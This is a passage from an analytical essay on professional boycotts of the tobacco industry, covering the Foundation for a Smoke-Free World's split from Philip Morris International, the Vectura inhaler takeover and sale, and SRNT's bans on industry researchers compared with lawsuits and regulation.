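Philip Morris International and the foundation ended their agreement in September 2023. Clifford Douglas, a veteran of tobacco control at the American Cancer Society and the University of Michigan, became chief executive the next month and reportedly negotiated the split before accepting the job. Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024) quotes him as saying that he made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away". The foundation would take no more money from the nicotine industry and would look for other funders. Asian Trader reports that the foundation hoped this would give it credibility with tobacco control advocates.

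The foundation's decision to give up its only large donor is the clearest sign that the boycott affected it. It would have had little reason to do so if respectable scientists had trusted it. The company's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. The revised plan would have cost the company up to $210 million between 2024 and 2029, or $105 million if it had kept paying $17.5 million a year. It ended the commitment with a single payment of $122.5 million, near the bottom of that range, so it might have accepted the deal even without the boycott.

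In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. In *Name Change Doesn't Change the Facts* (Richardson, 2024), the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said the foundation's work was still fully aligned with the company's interests. The WHO repeated in June that it would not work with the organisation and advised governments not to either.

The critics have some good reasons. The organisation still runs on money the company gave it, now mostly invested in corporate bonds, and its bylaws don't forbid it from accepting tobacco money again. STOP's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025), a briefing by a watchdog group that Bloomberg Philanthropies funds, adds that most of the grants still went to the same grantees. But the company no longer pays the organisation anything, which is a step towards the firewall the deans had asked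 about. Other foundations have little reason to break with their tobacco funders if doing so gains them nothing.

New donors have not replaced Philip Morris International. The organisation reported $34,698 in outside contributions in 2024 and $5,585 in 2025. It awarded 47 grants worth $19.5 million in 2024, far more than the roughly $4.4 million its investments earned. In June 2025 it announced job cuts and gave up its physical headquarters, and Douglas left. Its assets fell from about $129.3 million at the end of 2024 to $115.4 million at the end of 2025. At that rate the money would last about eight more years. The boycott may have kept new donors away, but the organisation can still spend what the company already gave it.

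### The takeover of Vectura

Vectura is a British company that makes inhalers and licenses inhaler technology to drug companies such as GSK and Novartis. Many of its products treat asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a group of lung conditions that smoking often causes. The inhalers came out of research at the University of Bath, where some of the tobacco industry's most persistent critics now work.

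In July 2021 Philip Morris International (2021) announced an offer for Vectura as part of what it called its "Beyond Nicotine" strategy. The offer gave Vectura an enterprise value (the value of its shares plus its debts, minus its cash) of £852 million, or about $1.2 billion. Vectura's board had already accepted a bid from Carlyle, a private equity firm, and the two bidders raised their offers in turn. The board recommended Philip Morris International's final offer of £1.1 billion in August, and the deal closed in September.

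Doctors had tried to prevent the deal. In the European Respiratory Society's *ERS letter regarding Philip Morris Vectura deal* (2021), the society's leaders told British ministers that the news was "appalling" to their more than 35,000 members. Tobacco Free Portfolios wrote to Vectura's shareholders that the company could lose grants and scientific partners under tobacco ownership. The warning proved accurate, but shareholders who sold at a good price would escape the consequences, which would fall on Vectura's scientists, who had no vote as employees.

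Some sanctions applied automatically. According to the *BTS statement*, the British Thoracic Society already refused membership to anyone who had done paid work for the tobacco industry in the previous ten years. It also barred companies with tobacco links from its meetings, and its journals refused tobacco-funded papers. The pharmacist Toby Capstick and the respiratory physician Nicholas Hopkinson (2021) wrote that such rules now covered Vectura's employees and anyone who continued to collaborate with them.

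Conference organisers acted within days of the deal. Tobacco Tactics' *Vectura* describes a letter, coordinated by the lung specialist Peter Barnes, in which academics threatened to boycott a drug formulation conference if Vectura took part. The organisers removed the company. The Drug Delivery to the Lungs conference then dropped it as a sponsor, and a Vectura representative left the conference committee. People who design inhalers find partners and customers at these meetings, so losing its place there probably hurt Vectura more than being barred from a few journals would have.

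On 14 January 2022 six respiratory organisations, including the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society, said in a joint statement that employees of tobacco-owned companies could no longer publish in their journals or present at their meetings. They also advised doctors and patients not to use these companies' new products when avoiding them was appropriate and safe. Medical Brief's *Publishing ban for researchers at tobacco industry-owned firms* (2022) reprints the statement.

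Moira Gilchrist of Philip Morris International accused the societies of "actively ostracising scientists" and of trying to stop doctors from prescribing proven medicines. Gregory Downey, president-elect of the American Thoracic Society, replied that the societies had never discouraged patients from using genuine medicines from a tobacco-owned company and never would. His reply seems to conflict with the societies' statement, which discouraged using new ones. The societies could have defended that advice by arguing that patients usually have good alternatives.

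### Wytse van den Bosch's grant

The takeover also affected researchers who had never worked for Vectura. One was Wytse van den Bosch, the young Dutch physician whose study the European Respiratory Society had allowed in its journal because his Vectura grant dated from 2018. Hopkinson took the opposite view, telling The BMJ's investigators that researchers should obviously cut ties once a tobacco company buys their funder, because otherwise they would be working with the industry and adding to its profits.

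The disputed paper was probably *Children with severe asthma have substantial structural airway changes on computed tomography* (van den Bosch, Lv and colleagues, 2024). It used chest scans of 131 children at a Rotterdam hospital and excluded any children who smoked. The hospital took all the scans between 2007 and 2019, before the takeover, and the journal accepted the paper almost two years after the takeover. It is hard to see how a cigarette company could have influenced the choice of question or the data. Refusing the paper would have deprived doctors of some information about sick children and done very little harm to the company.

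The joint statement did not clearly require a refusal either. The societies had barred employees of tobacco-owned companies and ruled out new links with those companies, but van den Bosch was not an employee and his grant was not a new link. Even so, he told the investigators that conferences and journals always ask first about tobacco connections, and that he has to say yes. "I am now affiliated with the tobacco industry myself," he said, according to The Medical Republic.

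In *What if… your research is suddenly affiliated with a tobacco manufacturing company?* (2024), he and his colleagues called the societies' reaction "very understandable" but said it had serious consequences for researchers with long-standing agreements. They asked the societies to find a way to avoid those consequences, and expected similar disputes over fast food and alcohol companies. The European Respiratory Society's decision to go by the date of the grant seems a sensible answer. It still excludes new tobacco-funded work, but doesn't require researchers to predict who will buy a funder three years later.

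### Why the company sold Vectura

On 17 September 2024 Philip Morris International's subsidiary Vectura Fertin Pharma announced that it was selling Vectura to Molex, an electronics firm with a medical devices business. Molex would pay £150 million upfront and up to £148 million later. The upfront payment was less than a fifth of even the £852 million valuation in the first offer, and the maximum total was about a third of it. Philip Morris International kept its own inhaled medicines in development and arranged for Vectura to continue working on them.

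The company blamed the boycott, saying that "unwarranted opposition to PMI's transformation" had affected Vectura's scientific engagement and its work developing and manufacturing products for other drug companies. Its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, said the sale would free Vectura from an "unreasonable burden of external constraints and criticism". This explanation is more believable because tobacco companies rarely admit that a sanction worked, and doing so could encourage critics to try it again. But the company also had a motive to blame its critics, because otherwise it would have had to tell shareholders that it had overpaid in a bidding war or run the business badly. The Telegraph's *Cigarette maker sells British inhaler business after backlash* (2024) reported that the backlash had "forced" the sale, which is more than the evidence shows.

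Few patients or doctors boycotted the inhalers. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *'Unresolvable conflict'* found that monthly prescriptions in England for inhalers with links to Vectura rose by 3% between September 2021 and March 2024, from 378,573 to 388,194. An information leaflet for patients in October 2023 made no visible difference. Katherine Hickman, who leads on respiratory care for the health service in West Yorkshire, said that most family doctors did not know about the link. Capstick criticised the takeover but would not switch patients who were doing well on a linked inhaler.

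Vectura's revenue fell by 32% in 2022, which the company attributed mainly to lost royalties from an expired patent. Its business partners' behaviour was mixed. GSK stressed that it was not in a partnership with Vectura and said it would not renew an expiring patent licence, though the licence had always been for a limited time. Novartis said it needed to keep using Vectura's technology. Mundipharma signed a new agreement with Vectura in April 2024, five months before the sale, to develop an inhaler with a less polluting propellant.

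Management may also have been a problem. Tobacco Reporter, a trade magazine, reported that Vectura's chief executive and finance chief resigned after the takeover, that Philip Morris International was finding its move into medicine harder than expected, and that it was looking for a partner to run Vectura's contract manufacturing. The executives may have resigned in reaction to the new owner, in which case their departures were partly an effect of the stigma.

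An expired patent lowers Vectura's value to any owner, so it can explain much of the low price but not why Philip Morris International wanted to sell. The boycott applied only while a tobacco company owned Vectura, so it would end if a medical devices firm bought the company. Philip Morris International's lack of experience with medicines would also stop being a problem under a new owner. The boycott and poor management are therefore the best explanations for the sale, and the boycott probably mattered, since the company named the kinds of relationships that the conferences and societies had cut off. Separating the two effects would require a list of the contracts Vectura lost and its customers' reasons.

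If the boycott did work, it worked on a business that, unlike a cigarette business, depended on the goodwill of doctors, scientists and drug companies. Philip Morris International stayed in both healthcare and cigarettes after the sale, and in 2025 it gave what was left of the subsidiary a new name, Aspeya. Michigan Public's *Philip Morris sells asthma inhaler company, citing 'unwarranted opposition' to its goals* (2024) quotes campaigners who did not welcome the company's explanation or its plans. Asthma + Lung UK said it was not yet clear whether the company would continue to profit from inhalers.

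The sale may not end the consequences for Vectura's staff either. If a scientist worked at Vectura in 2024, the British Thoracic Society's ten-year rule, read literally, would exclude that scientist until 2034, even though he or she didn't choose to work for a tobacco company and no longer does.

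## Researchers' testimony on exclusion from a scientific society

Respiratory societies excluded Vectura's scientists within months of the takeover. The Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT) acted against tobacco company scientists much more slowly, over fourteen years, and then asked its members about the divisions in the field. Their answers give some idea of how a sanction affects scientists, though most respondents were not among those SRNT had excluded.

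### How SRNT tightened its rules

SRNT had refused industry money since 2001, but company scientists could still join. According to SRNT (2025), the board barred tobacco company employees from membership in 2010. By 2017 it had also stopped them from reviewing abstracts for the annual meeting and papers for the society's journal, *Nicotine & Tobacco Research*. In 2021 it barred them from attending the meeting. In spring 2024 it barred industry-funded research from the meeting and the journal, whoever the authors were.

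That list omits the journal's own ban. *Crossing the Divide* (Olson, 2021) quotes a notice in which the journal's editors said company employees could no longer submit work "in any format". Months earlier, the editor, Marcus Munafò, had defended publishing an industry article. *NTR Clarifies Tobacco Industry Policy* (Cross, 2021) reports his remark that the journal rarely published such articles but that "for some even one article is too many". Munafò also explained that the journal broadly followed the society's policies, so once the board had banned employees from the meeting, the journal stopped accepting their submissions.

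The 2021 ban was a response to how company staff had behaved. *Tobacco staff banned from global smoking research conference for 'unprofessional' behaviour*, a City AM article based on a report in *The Times*, describes a two-year review and a rise in complaints. Members said that company employees had been disrespectful to presenters, gone to members-only meetings, and used SRNT's name in press releases to imply that it endorsed their findings. SRNT could have dealt with the disrespect by removing the individuals responsible. The press releases are a better reason for a general ban, because any company scientist who presented a poster could give the company material for one.

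David O'Reilly, the head of science at British American Tobacco, asked SRNT in an open letter that August to let company scientists back in. O'Reilly argued, as quoted in Vaping Post, that the ban broke the society's own code of conduct and hindered new knowledge. O'Reilly also pointed out that companies must routinely give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence about their products, and said that some of the best science in the field therefore came from them. Independent scientists would benefit from questioning that work in public, but the FDA receives the evidence whether or not SRNT lets company scientists present it.

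A ban on attendance also cannot stop a company from using the society's reputation. BAT's *2021 is a critical year for tobacco harm reduction* promotes vaping by quoting 15 past presidents of SRNT, who wanted people to take seriously vaping's potential to help adult smokers.

### Why the board banned industry-funded research

The 2024 ban began with SRNT's Racial Equity Task Force, which recommended it in 2022 because of the industry's long history of racism. The board took up the recommendation in September 2023 and accepted it after months of discussion. The board later restated the reason because members seemed to have misunderstood it. As evidence, SRNT cites the US Surgeon General's findings on menthol cigarettes and on concentrated marketing in neighbourhoods with more Black, Hispanic and poorer residents.

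Most journals had justified their bans by saying that the industry distorts science. SRNT's stated reason would apply equally if a cigarette company paid for a flawless study and published all the raw data, so arguments about peer review and disclosure don't answer it. But the ban's supporters can't use evidence of biased results to defend this reason, and they would have to explain why it doesn't also cover research funded by, for example, a brewer that targets poor neighbourhoods. A company can do little to get such a ban lifted, because changing how it shares data wouldn't change what it did for decades.

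SRNT's current rules also bar industry sponsors and exhibitors, and forbid the society to invest its reserves in ways known to benefit the industry. The definition of the industry covers importers, distributors and industry-sponsored advocacy groups, as well as the subsidiaries, law firms and foundations mentioned earlier. Read literally, the clause on foundations that have ever received a manufacturer's money might cover Truth Initiative, which cigarette companies had to fund under a legal settlement, though the board presumably didn't intend that.

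The rules treat employees and grantees differently. A toxicologist employed by a cigarette company can't join the society or attend its meetings. A professor with a grant from the same company can do both, but can't present work the company paid for.

### Two or three papers a year

Little industry-funded work remained for SRNT to exclude by the time of its 2024 ban. SRNT says that its journal had been publishing no more than two or three industry-funded papers a year out of more than 120 (about 2%), and that its annual meeting had fewer than 10 industry-funded posters out of more than 1,200 submissions (less than 1%). The board expected the new rule to have "minimal impact".

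SRNT attributes the low numbers to its earlier restrictions. If that's right, the restrictions may have deterred companies from doing or funding some studies, or the companies may have done the same studies and taken them elsewhere. SRNT would have very few industry papers either way, so we can't tell from its counts which happened. It's also unclear how far the numbers fell, because SRNT gives no figures for earlier years, and Munafò was already calling industry papers rare before the journal barred company employees.

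Other evidence suggests that company research moved elsewhere rather than stopped, at least until 2021. Braun and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers with an industry-employed author more than tripled between 2009 and 2021, while SRNT took its first three steps. Matthes and colleagues counted hundreds of company posters at other scientific events. Companies evidently kept doing research, though SRNT's rules may have stopped particular studies. Someone could test this by listing the company scientists who presented at SRNT before 2021 and finding out where their next studies appeared.

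The journal doesn't seem to have suffered. SRNT (2026) reports that submissions rose 6% from the previous year and that the acceptance rate stayed at 26%. The editor, Caitlin Notley, did have to deal with a few authors who had not disclosed conflicts of interest.

### The two commentaries

The journal printed a commentary on each side in 2024. In the August issue, Rose, Tan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Commercial Tobacco and Nicotine Industry-Funded Research Has No Place in SRNT* that industry-funded research undermines the field's integrity. The board had already announced its ban, but they asked SRNT to go further by barring anyone who receives financial support from the industry and by counting every company that makes or sells commercial nicotine products as part of the industry. All of them belonged to SRNT's Health Equity Network, whose members study health inequalities.

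K. Michael Cummings, Matthew Carpenter and colleagues took the other side in a commentary, *Open Science, Transparency, and Disclosure of Data*. Braznell, who disputed their position, summarised it as holding that scientific merit should be the main test of what gets presented or published. An open-data rule could reveal omissions like the one in the Japanese spousal study, but it wouldn't address the Task Force's objection to the companies' treatment of minorities.

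Three of the pro-ban commentary's authors met the board on 1 October 2024. According to SRNT's *Facilitated Board Discussion Report* (2024), they answered the charge of censorship by saying that companies can still present their science, and interested members can still read it, just not through SRNT. They said they could see what the industry gained from taking part in SRNT but not what SRNT gained, and that some members had left the society over its dealings with the industry.

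That last point matters if it's true of more than a handful of people, because other scientists may avoid a meeting that is open to company staff. In February 2025 the board held a session with the Indigenous Circle, a group within SRNT's Oceania chapter. SRNT (2025) notes that speakers there described Indigenous and racialised researchers' concerns about the tobacco and vaping industries, and stressed the need for a supportive environment free of industry influence. For these researchers, letting the companies in had reduced openness, though O'Reilly wrote in the letter as if only exclusion could do that.

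Both sides of the dispute are still represented in the society. Carpenter sits on SRNT's 2025–26 board, and Raglan Maddox, who signed the pro-ban commentary, has served on the board of the Oceania chapter.

### Consultants and independent vaping firms

Before 2024, SRNT's rules excluded tobacco company employees but not the consultants those companies hired. In 2022, three consultants with funding from a British American Tobacco subsidiary wrote to the society's journal to criticise a review it had published by Emily Banks and colleagues at the Australian National University. The review had concluded that as smoking becomes rarer, the remaining smokers don't become harder to help.

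Banks, Harris and colleagues (2022) responded to the consultants in *Tobacco Control Continues to Work as Smoking Prevalence Declines*. They restated their conclusion but refused to answer specific points, because their research group does not engage with people the industry funds. They asked the journal to bar industry-funded authors as well as industry employees, and warned that companies cite such letters as proof that a paper is flawed, regardless of any reply. This risk is real, but the refusal left readers without an assessment of the consultants' criticisms from the people best placed to give one.

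The 2024 ban covers papers that a company pays for, but a consultant can still join SRNT and attend its meeting. The pro-ban authors told the board that consultants should face the same rules as employees until five years after their last industry work. They took the five-year period from SRNT's existing disclosure rule and suggested counting anyone with industry funding to disclose as a consultant. This would be simple to administer, but members could be expelled for what they honestly disclose, and the society relies on them to disclose it.

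SRNT doesn't count independent vaping firms as part of the tobacco industry, which has led to a similar argument. Olson complained in 2021 that a firm using synthetic nicotine to sidestep FDA regulation could therefore submit research, while scientists at the e-cigarette maker Juul could not, because the cigarette company Altria owned part of Juul. The pro-ban authors also thought the distinction made no sense, but they wanted the journal to refuse all companies' research except that of drug companies making medicinal nicotine, whereas Olson wanted it to judge everybody's work on its rigour.

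They supported the wider ban by arguing that Juul had been deceptive about its research and that nicotine firms market to young people. Soule, Rossheim and colleagues (2024) add in *Hidden flaws in e-cigarette industry-funded studies* that such studies may look sound at first glance, and that their findings often contradict those of other studies. But the Task Force's reason applies less well to these firms than to cigarette makers, because a vaping company founded ten years ago has no decades-long record of targeting minorities.

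In 2025, before the main society had decided, the Oceania chapter adopted a rule that members and attendees must not have worked for, consulted for or received financial support from tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine companies in the past five years. SRNT-Oceania includes support that comes through third parties, and names Global Action to End Smoking, formerly the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, as an example. It exempts money that a company pays under a court order and does not control, which avoids the difficulty about Truth Initiative.

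### What members told the society

In November 2018, a consultant surveyed 29 SRNT members whom the society had picked to represent different disciplines, regions, career stages and views on e-cigarettes. All of them replied. Sterner (2019) found in *SRNT Stakeholder Survey Report* that 80% wanted SRNT to stay open to industry-funded research as long as authors disclosed the funding, while the other 20% wanted no industry participation. Everyone agreed that company employees should not be members.

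In 2024 the board adopted a ban that about four-fifths of this group had opposed. This isn't good evidence that the board defied its members as a whole, because 29 chosen people are a poor sample and opinions may have changed in five years. Some of Sterner's percentages are also hard to reconcile. More than half of respondents called grants from e-cigarette and tobacco companies unequivocally the same, yet more than 75% apparently thought e-cigarette money could be viewed differently.

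After announcing the ban, the board surveyed the whole membership in September 2024 but didn't ask about the ban. SRNT's *Core Organization Values Survey Results* (2025) covers 194 participants' views on four proposed values: scientific excellence, diversity of opinion, respect for all people, and transparent leadership. The board reported almost unanimous support and took this as confirmation that members have more in common than they realise. But one respondent wrote that the values "are hard to disagree with".

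The written comments show a disagreement that the ratings did not capture. One member hoped that the value of scientific excellence would lead SRNT to welcome industry research again "with FULL DISCLOSURES". Another answered the same question by objecting to industry papers in the journal. A third doubted that SRNT could argue without bias for evidence-based policy if it censored the industry's evidence. The board would have learned much more from one direct question about the ban than from its many questions about values.

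The board also heard from members in person. It met contributors to both commentaries in October 2024, with an outside consultant as facilitator. In December it held two sessions open to any member and invited written comments. People who volunteer for such sessions tend to have strong views, so the board could use the sessions to learn what the arguments were, but not to reliably estimate how many members held each view.

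### Trainees

The most worrying testimony came from trainees and early-career researchers. Ten of them met for an hour on 18 November 2024. The leaders of SRNT's Trainee Network had asked board members to stay away and had asked an outside facilitator to run the session, because trainees feared that saying the wrong thing could hurt their careers.

According to the facilitator's report (SRNT, 2025), all ten agreed that the current controversies put them in an uncomfortable position. They worried about offending senior researchers with strong views on harm reduction, health equity or industry bans, and thought they could lose grants and collaborations for being on the "wrong side". Most found the arguments on the society's email list intimidating. But they also said that the benefits of belonging to SRNT outweighed these concerns.

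In one story, a senior researcher berated a trainee who had presented a poster. The researcher disliked the trainee's position, apparently on harm reduction. The trainee ended up in tears and considered giving up the research. Everyone on the call nodded at this story. The facilitator called it "a sort of 'urban legend'", meaning that trainees now thought this could happen to any of them. The report doesn't name the people involved or give the senior researcher's side, so the story is better evidence of what trainees fear than of what happened.

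Ten volunteers can't show how common the fear is. Trainees who felt comfortable had less reason to come, and those who had already left the field couldn't attend. Still, the trainees' representatives had taken steps to keep the board out of the room, which supports what the trainees said, even though people sometimes exaggerate their fears to a sympathetic listener.

It's less clear that the bans caused the fear. Carroll, Denlinger-Apte and colleagues (2020) described similar pressure in *Polarization Within the Field of Tobacco and Nicotine Science*, before SRNT barred anyone from its meeting. They wrote that early-career scientists may inherit a side in the e-cigarette debate from their mentors or feel pushed to take one, though they acknowledged that their experience didn't represent every trainee's. Cross (2020) quotes their worry that training would perpetuate polarised views and slow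 progress against tobacco-related disease. By January 2024, before the last ban, the problem was familiar enough that the journal published mentoring advice on it, *Guidance for Addressing Conflicts, Bias, and Growth* (Stroup, Villanti and colleagues, 2024).

The quarrel over e-cigarettes came first and probably explains much of the fear. The bans gave members a second dispute, with higher stakes because the losing side could lose access to the society.

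### Recruitment by the companies

The trainees also said they didn't know whom they could trust to advise them about jobs outside universities. Exclusion may be making it harder for tobacco companies to recruit if young scientists are afraid to ask about working for one. Companies could once recruit at SRNT's meeting. Mohamadi Sarkar, a tenured professor of pharmacology, told Olson that Altria's scientists approached him about a job after he presented at an SRNT conference. His first reaction was "Heck no!", but he took the job. Company scientists haven't been able to recruit at the meeting since 2021.

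Sarkar recalled that academic friends then began to distance themselves from him. He had joined the company about 19 years before the 2021 interview, so this began well before SRNT had any rule against company employees. Brian Erkkila, who went from the FDA to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and then to the tobacco company Swedish Match, expected some former colleagues to "write me off". Neither left the industry because of this.

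Olson describes a trend of tobacco companies hiring from academia, government and unrelated industries. One of British American Tobacco's research heads had spent 20 years at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. This suggests that the stigma hasn't cut off the supply of scientists. But a trade magazine's interviews with people who accepted such jobs can't show how many others refused, or how much more the companies had to pay.

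### Suspicion of researchers without industry money

Some supporters of harm reduction complain that colleagues distrust them for their views even when they take no industry money. A ban on a funder shouldn't affect these researchers, so if the complaint is right, the sanction has spread well beyond its target.

There is little documented evidence that researchers without industry ties are penalised for their views on harm reduction. The berated trainee's case fits, because the objection was to a position rather than to the science, but the facilitator didn't report who funded the work. In the 2018 survey, one member wrote that colleagues increasingly saw challenges to established ideas as "indicators of disloyalty" to public health instead of good-faith attempts to improve the science. Sterner thought this remark captured what most respondents had said about the positions people were taking.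 In *The State of Academic Research on Nicotine, Part 1*, Selya objects that people use conflicts of interest as a reason to deplatform research instead of a reason for healthy scepticism, but that complaint is about how the field treats researchers who do have conflicts. None of these accounts identifies a researcher without industry ties who lost a grant, a job or an invitation over such views.

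The pro-ban authors replied to the board that harm reduction was not the issue. In their view, independent researchers can decide for themselves whether nicotine products have a place in harm reduction, and SRNT should care only about who paid. SRNT's formal conduct is consistent with this view. Its European chapter invited a keynote lecture on tobacco harm reduction in September 2025, and SRNT's code of conduct promises members an environment free of harassment regardless of their employer, funding source or views on divisive issues.

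It is hard in practice to separate researchers' funding from their opinions. Companies have hidden their funding before, as Philip Morris Japan did at Kyoto University, so colleagues have some reason to wonder who paid for an argument that suits the industry. If 100 researchers write favourably about vaping and 10 of them hide industry funding, a colleague who distrusts all 100 is wrong about 90, who can't easily prove that they have nothing to hide. The Oceania chapter's policy adds to the difficulty by describing "harm reduction" as a term the industry has co-opted, which could make using the phrase seem like a sign of industry ties.

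In March 2025 the board promised to tackle the vitriol and try to stop members attacking trainees over their positions. It has since organised online sessions in which trainees can talk to one another and, towards the end, to board members. But many SRNT members lost research grants in 2025 because of changes in US government funding, and SRNT found that younger scientists were struggling. If some of them now leave tobacco research, it will be hard to tell whether hostility or lost funding drove them out.

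## Comparing sanctions with lawsuits, regulation and public stigma

The tobacco sanctions have deprived researchers of grants, strained their friendships and made trainees anxious, so it matters whether the sanctions also changed how the tobacco companies behaved. Sanctions were only one pressure on them. Over the same decades, states sued the companies, courts released their files, and legislators raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors.

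Nobody has measured these pressures against one another, but the dates, the sales figures and the wording of the legal documents rule out some explanations. Lawsuits and prices explain companies' statements about health and their cigarette sales much better than sanctions do. Sanctions more plausibly changed how companies funded science, mostly after 2000.

### The order of events

| Years | Lawsuits, laws and documents | Professional sanctions | What the companies did |
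|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | US bans smoking on most domestic flights | World Conference on Tobacco or Health excludes industry staff | |
| 1994–95 | Brown & Williamson papers leak | American Thoracic Society journals refuse tobacco-funded work | |
| 1998–99 | Master Settlement Agreement; federal racketeering suit | | Joint research bodies close; Philip Morris acknowledges the medical consensus on smoking |
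| 2000–01 | | SRNT refuses industry money | Philip Morris starts a new university grant program |
| 2004–06 | WHO tobacco treaty takes effect; racketeering judgment | California departments vote to refuse tobacco money | |
| 2008–09 | Federal cigarette tax rises to $1.01 a pack | | Philip Morris closes the grant program |
| 2010–13 | | *PLoS Medicine* and the *BMJ* refuse tobacco-funded papers | |
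| 2017–18 | Court-ordered corrective statements appear | Public health schools refuse the new foundation's money | Philip Morris International starts its foundation |

Cigarette sales had been falling since 1981, and the industry had begun to concede some of the risks by 1992, so the journals can't have started either change. The end of the university grants, the foundation's split from its funder and the sale of Vectura all came after sanctions, but they also came after many other events, so the timing alone doesn't show that sanctions caused them.

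The WHO's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, is hard to classify as either a professional sanction or regulation. Its Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, and guidelines from 2008 advise officials to limit contact with the companies and refuse partnerships. These measures resemble a professional exclusion, but international law backs them. The WHO cited the guidelines in 2017 when it refused to work with Philip Morris International's foundation, so the boycott of the foundation was not solely the work of scientists.

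The article's reach is limited, though. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Dutch universities kept their ties to the tobacco industry even though the Netherlands had ratified it.

### How the law closed the industry's research bodies

The clearest change in how cigarette companies funded science came from the 1998 settlement (text posted by the Idaho Attorney General, 2018). It closed the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the companies' lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute. The center had 45 days to shut down after final approval. The companies also promised not to recreate the council "or its function in any form".

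The American Thoracic Society's ban preceded these closures by three years but seems unlikely to have caused them. The council kept operating after the ban and closed under a plan it had negotiated with New York's attorney general.

However, the settlement barred the companies from recreating only one of the three bodies, the council. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that they could bring back the other two under certain rules. For example, a new trade association needed lawyers who didn't also work for its members, and for seven years state officials could inspect its records if they suspected a violation. Those rules covered associations, but Philip Morris's External Research Program belonged to a single company, which may be why Philip Morris could open it in the center's old offices.

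The clause on suppressing research had a similar gap. It barred companies from agreeing with one another to limit research on smoking and health, but it didn't stop a company from shelving its own findings or require any company to do research.

A federal court closed part of the first gap in August 2006, at the end of the government's racketeering case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* forbade the companies to recreate the "form or function" of either the center or the council. Philip Morris closed its grant program eighteen months later. An appeals court had put the order on hold, so the company didn't yet have to comply, but it may not have wanted to defend a program so similar to the center while its appeal was pending. That possibility weakens the case that university bans caused the closure.

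Companies also found ways around legal risk, much as they did around journal bans. Before the trial, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that they had kept funding "special projects" after they stopped running them through the council, and that they often paid the same scientist through different sources.

The best case for sanctions is Philip Morris International's foundation, which neither the settlement nor the court order covered. The boycott was the strongest outside pressure on the foundation, though the company may have had other reasons for cutting its payments.

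### Newspaper coverage from 1980 to 2016

Perhaps the companies changed mainly because the public came to despise them, and less because of courts or scientists. Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2024), in *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, traced this stigma through 11,007 articles about tobacco and smoking in five newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

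They used structural topic modelling, in which a program finds topics, or groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "lawsuit", "lawyer" and "state", and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. The method can also relate topics to the year and to the people an article mentions, whom the researchers sorted into the industry and its allies, government, and anti-smoking groups. Statistical checks supported using between 40 and 60 topics, and the researchers chose 50 after reading the results. They then selected 367 representative articles and coded more than 500 quotations by hand.

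They divide the coverage into three phases. From 1980 to 1992, the debate was mostly about whether smoking causes harm, especially to people nearby. From 1993 to 2010, it was about who was responsible, peaking around 1998 over lawsuits and again around 2005 over smoking bans and taxes. From 2011 to 2016, it turned to what society should treat as normal, in articles on warning labels, youth smoking and quitting.

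The companies slowed this process by changing their defence as the debate changed. In the 1980s they disputed the evidence and played down the risks. In the 1990s they denied accusations, withheld documents and attacked their accusers. When Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, said the company had lied about the dangers of tobacco, its lawyers attacked his character. Companies later advertised their court victories and their good citizenship. After 2010 they often declined to comment, but still fought measures they thought they could defeat, such as graphic warning labels. Aranda and colleagues conclude that the stigma was always "partial and contested".

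The study can't show what caused what, as Aranda and colleagues acknowledge. They also dated the phases partly by known events, so it isn't surprising that lawsuits dominate the years around the settlement.

None of the 50 topics concerns professional sanctions. The nearest, on the companies' influence over science, the media and politicians, was not among the leading topics in any phase. But an average topic accounts for about 220 articles' worth of text, so a dozen reports about journal bans would be too few to form a topic of their own. Newspaper readers probably heard little about the sanctions, but this doesn't show whether the companies cared about them.

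In 1992 the *New York Times* reported a poll in which nine in ten people thought secondhand smoke harmful. The first journal ban came three years later. Medical editors therefore acted against an industry that already had a bad reputation, and public stigma probably contributed to the sanctions at least as much as they added to it.

### Admissions and corrective statements

The companies' public statements about health changed slowly, usually around the time of a lawsuit. In 1992 the Tobacco Institute said "We recognize the risks associated with smoking", though it still denied that secondhand smoke causes disease. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, as part of a deal with states that were suing it. Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on its website in October 1999, weeks after the federal government filed its racketeering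 suit. By then the 1998 settlement had also barred companies from materially misrepresenting the health effects of tobacco products, though they could still take any position in court or before a regulator.

In the racketeering case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had defrauded the public for decades. She found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged (Kessler, 2006). California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her finding that the companies "suppressed research" and reports that she did not find Liggett liable.

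The order banned words such as "light", "mild" and "low tar" from cigarette brands and advertising. It also required corrective statements on five subjects:

- the health effects of smoking
- addiction
- the lack of any real benefit from "light" cigarettes
- the companies' manipulation of nicotine delivery
- secondhand smoke

The companies appealed for years. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), the appeals court upheld most of the order. A month later, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and the companies argued that this made further fraud unlikely and the order unnecessary. Courthouse News reports that the courts rejected this argument.

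The companies later won a ruling on the wording of the statements. According to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015), racketeering law lets a court prevent future violations but not punish past ones, so the court could not make the companies announce that they had deliberately deceived the public. The statements finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

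These statements took eleven years, while a journal can change its rules in a day. But no journal could have made a cigarette company publish them, and there is no sign that any of the earlier admissions was a response to a professional sanction.

### Cigarette sales

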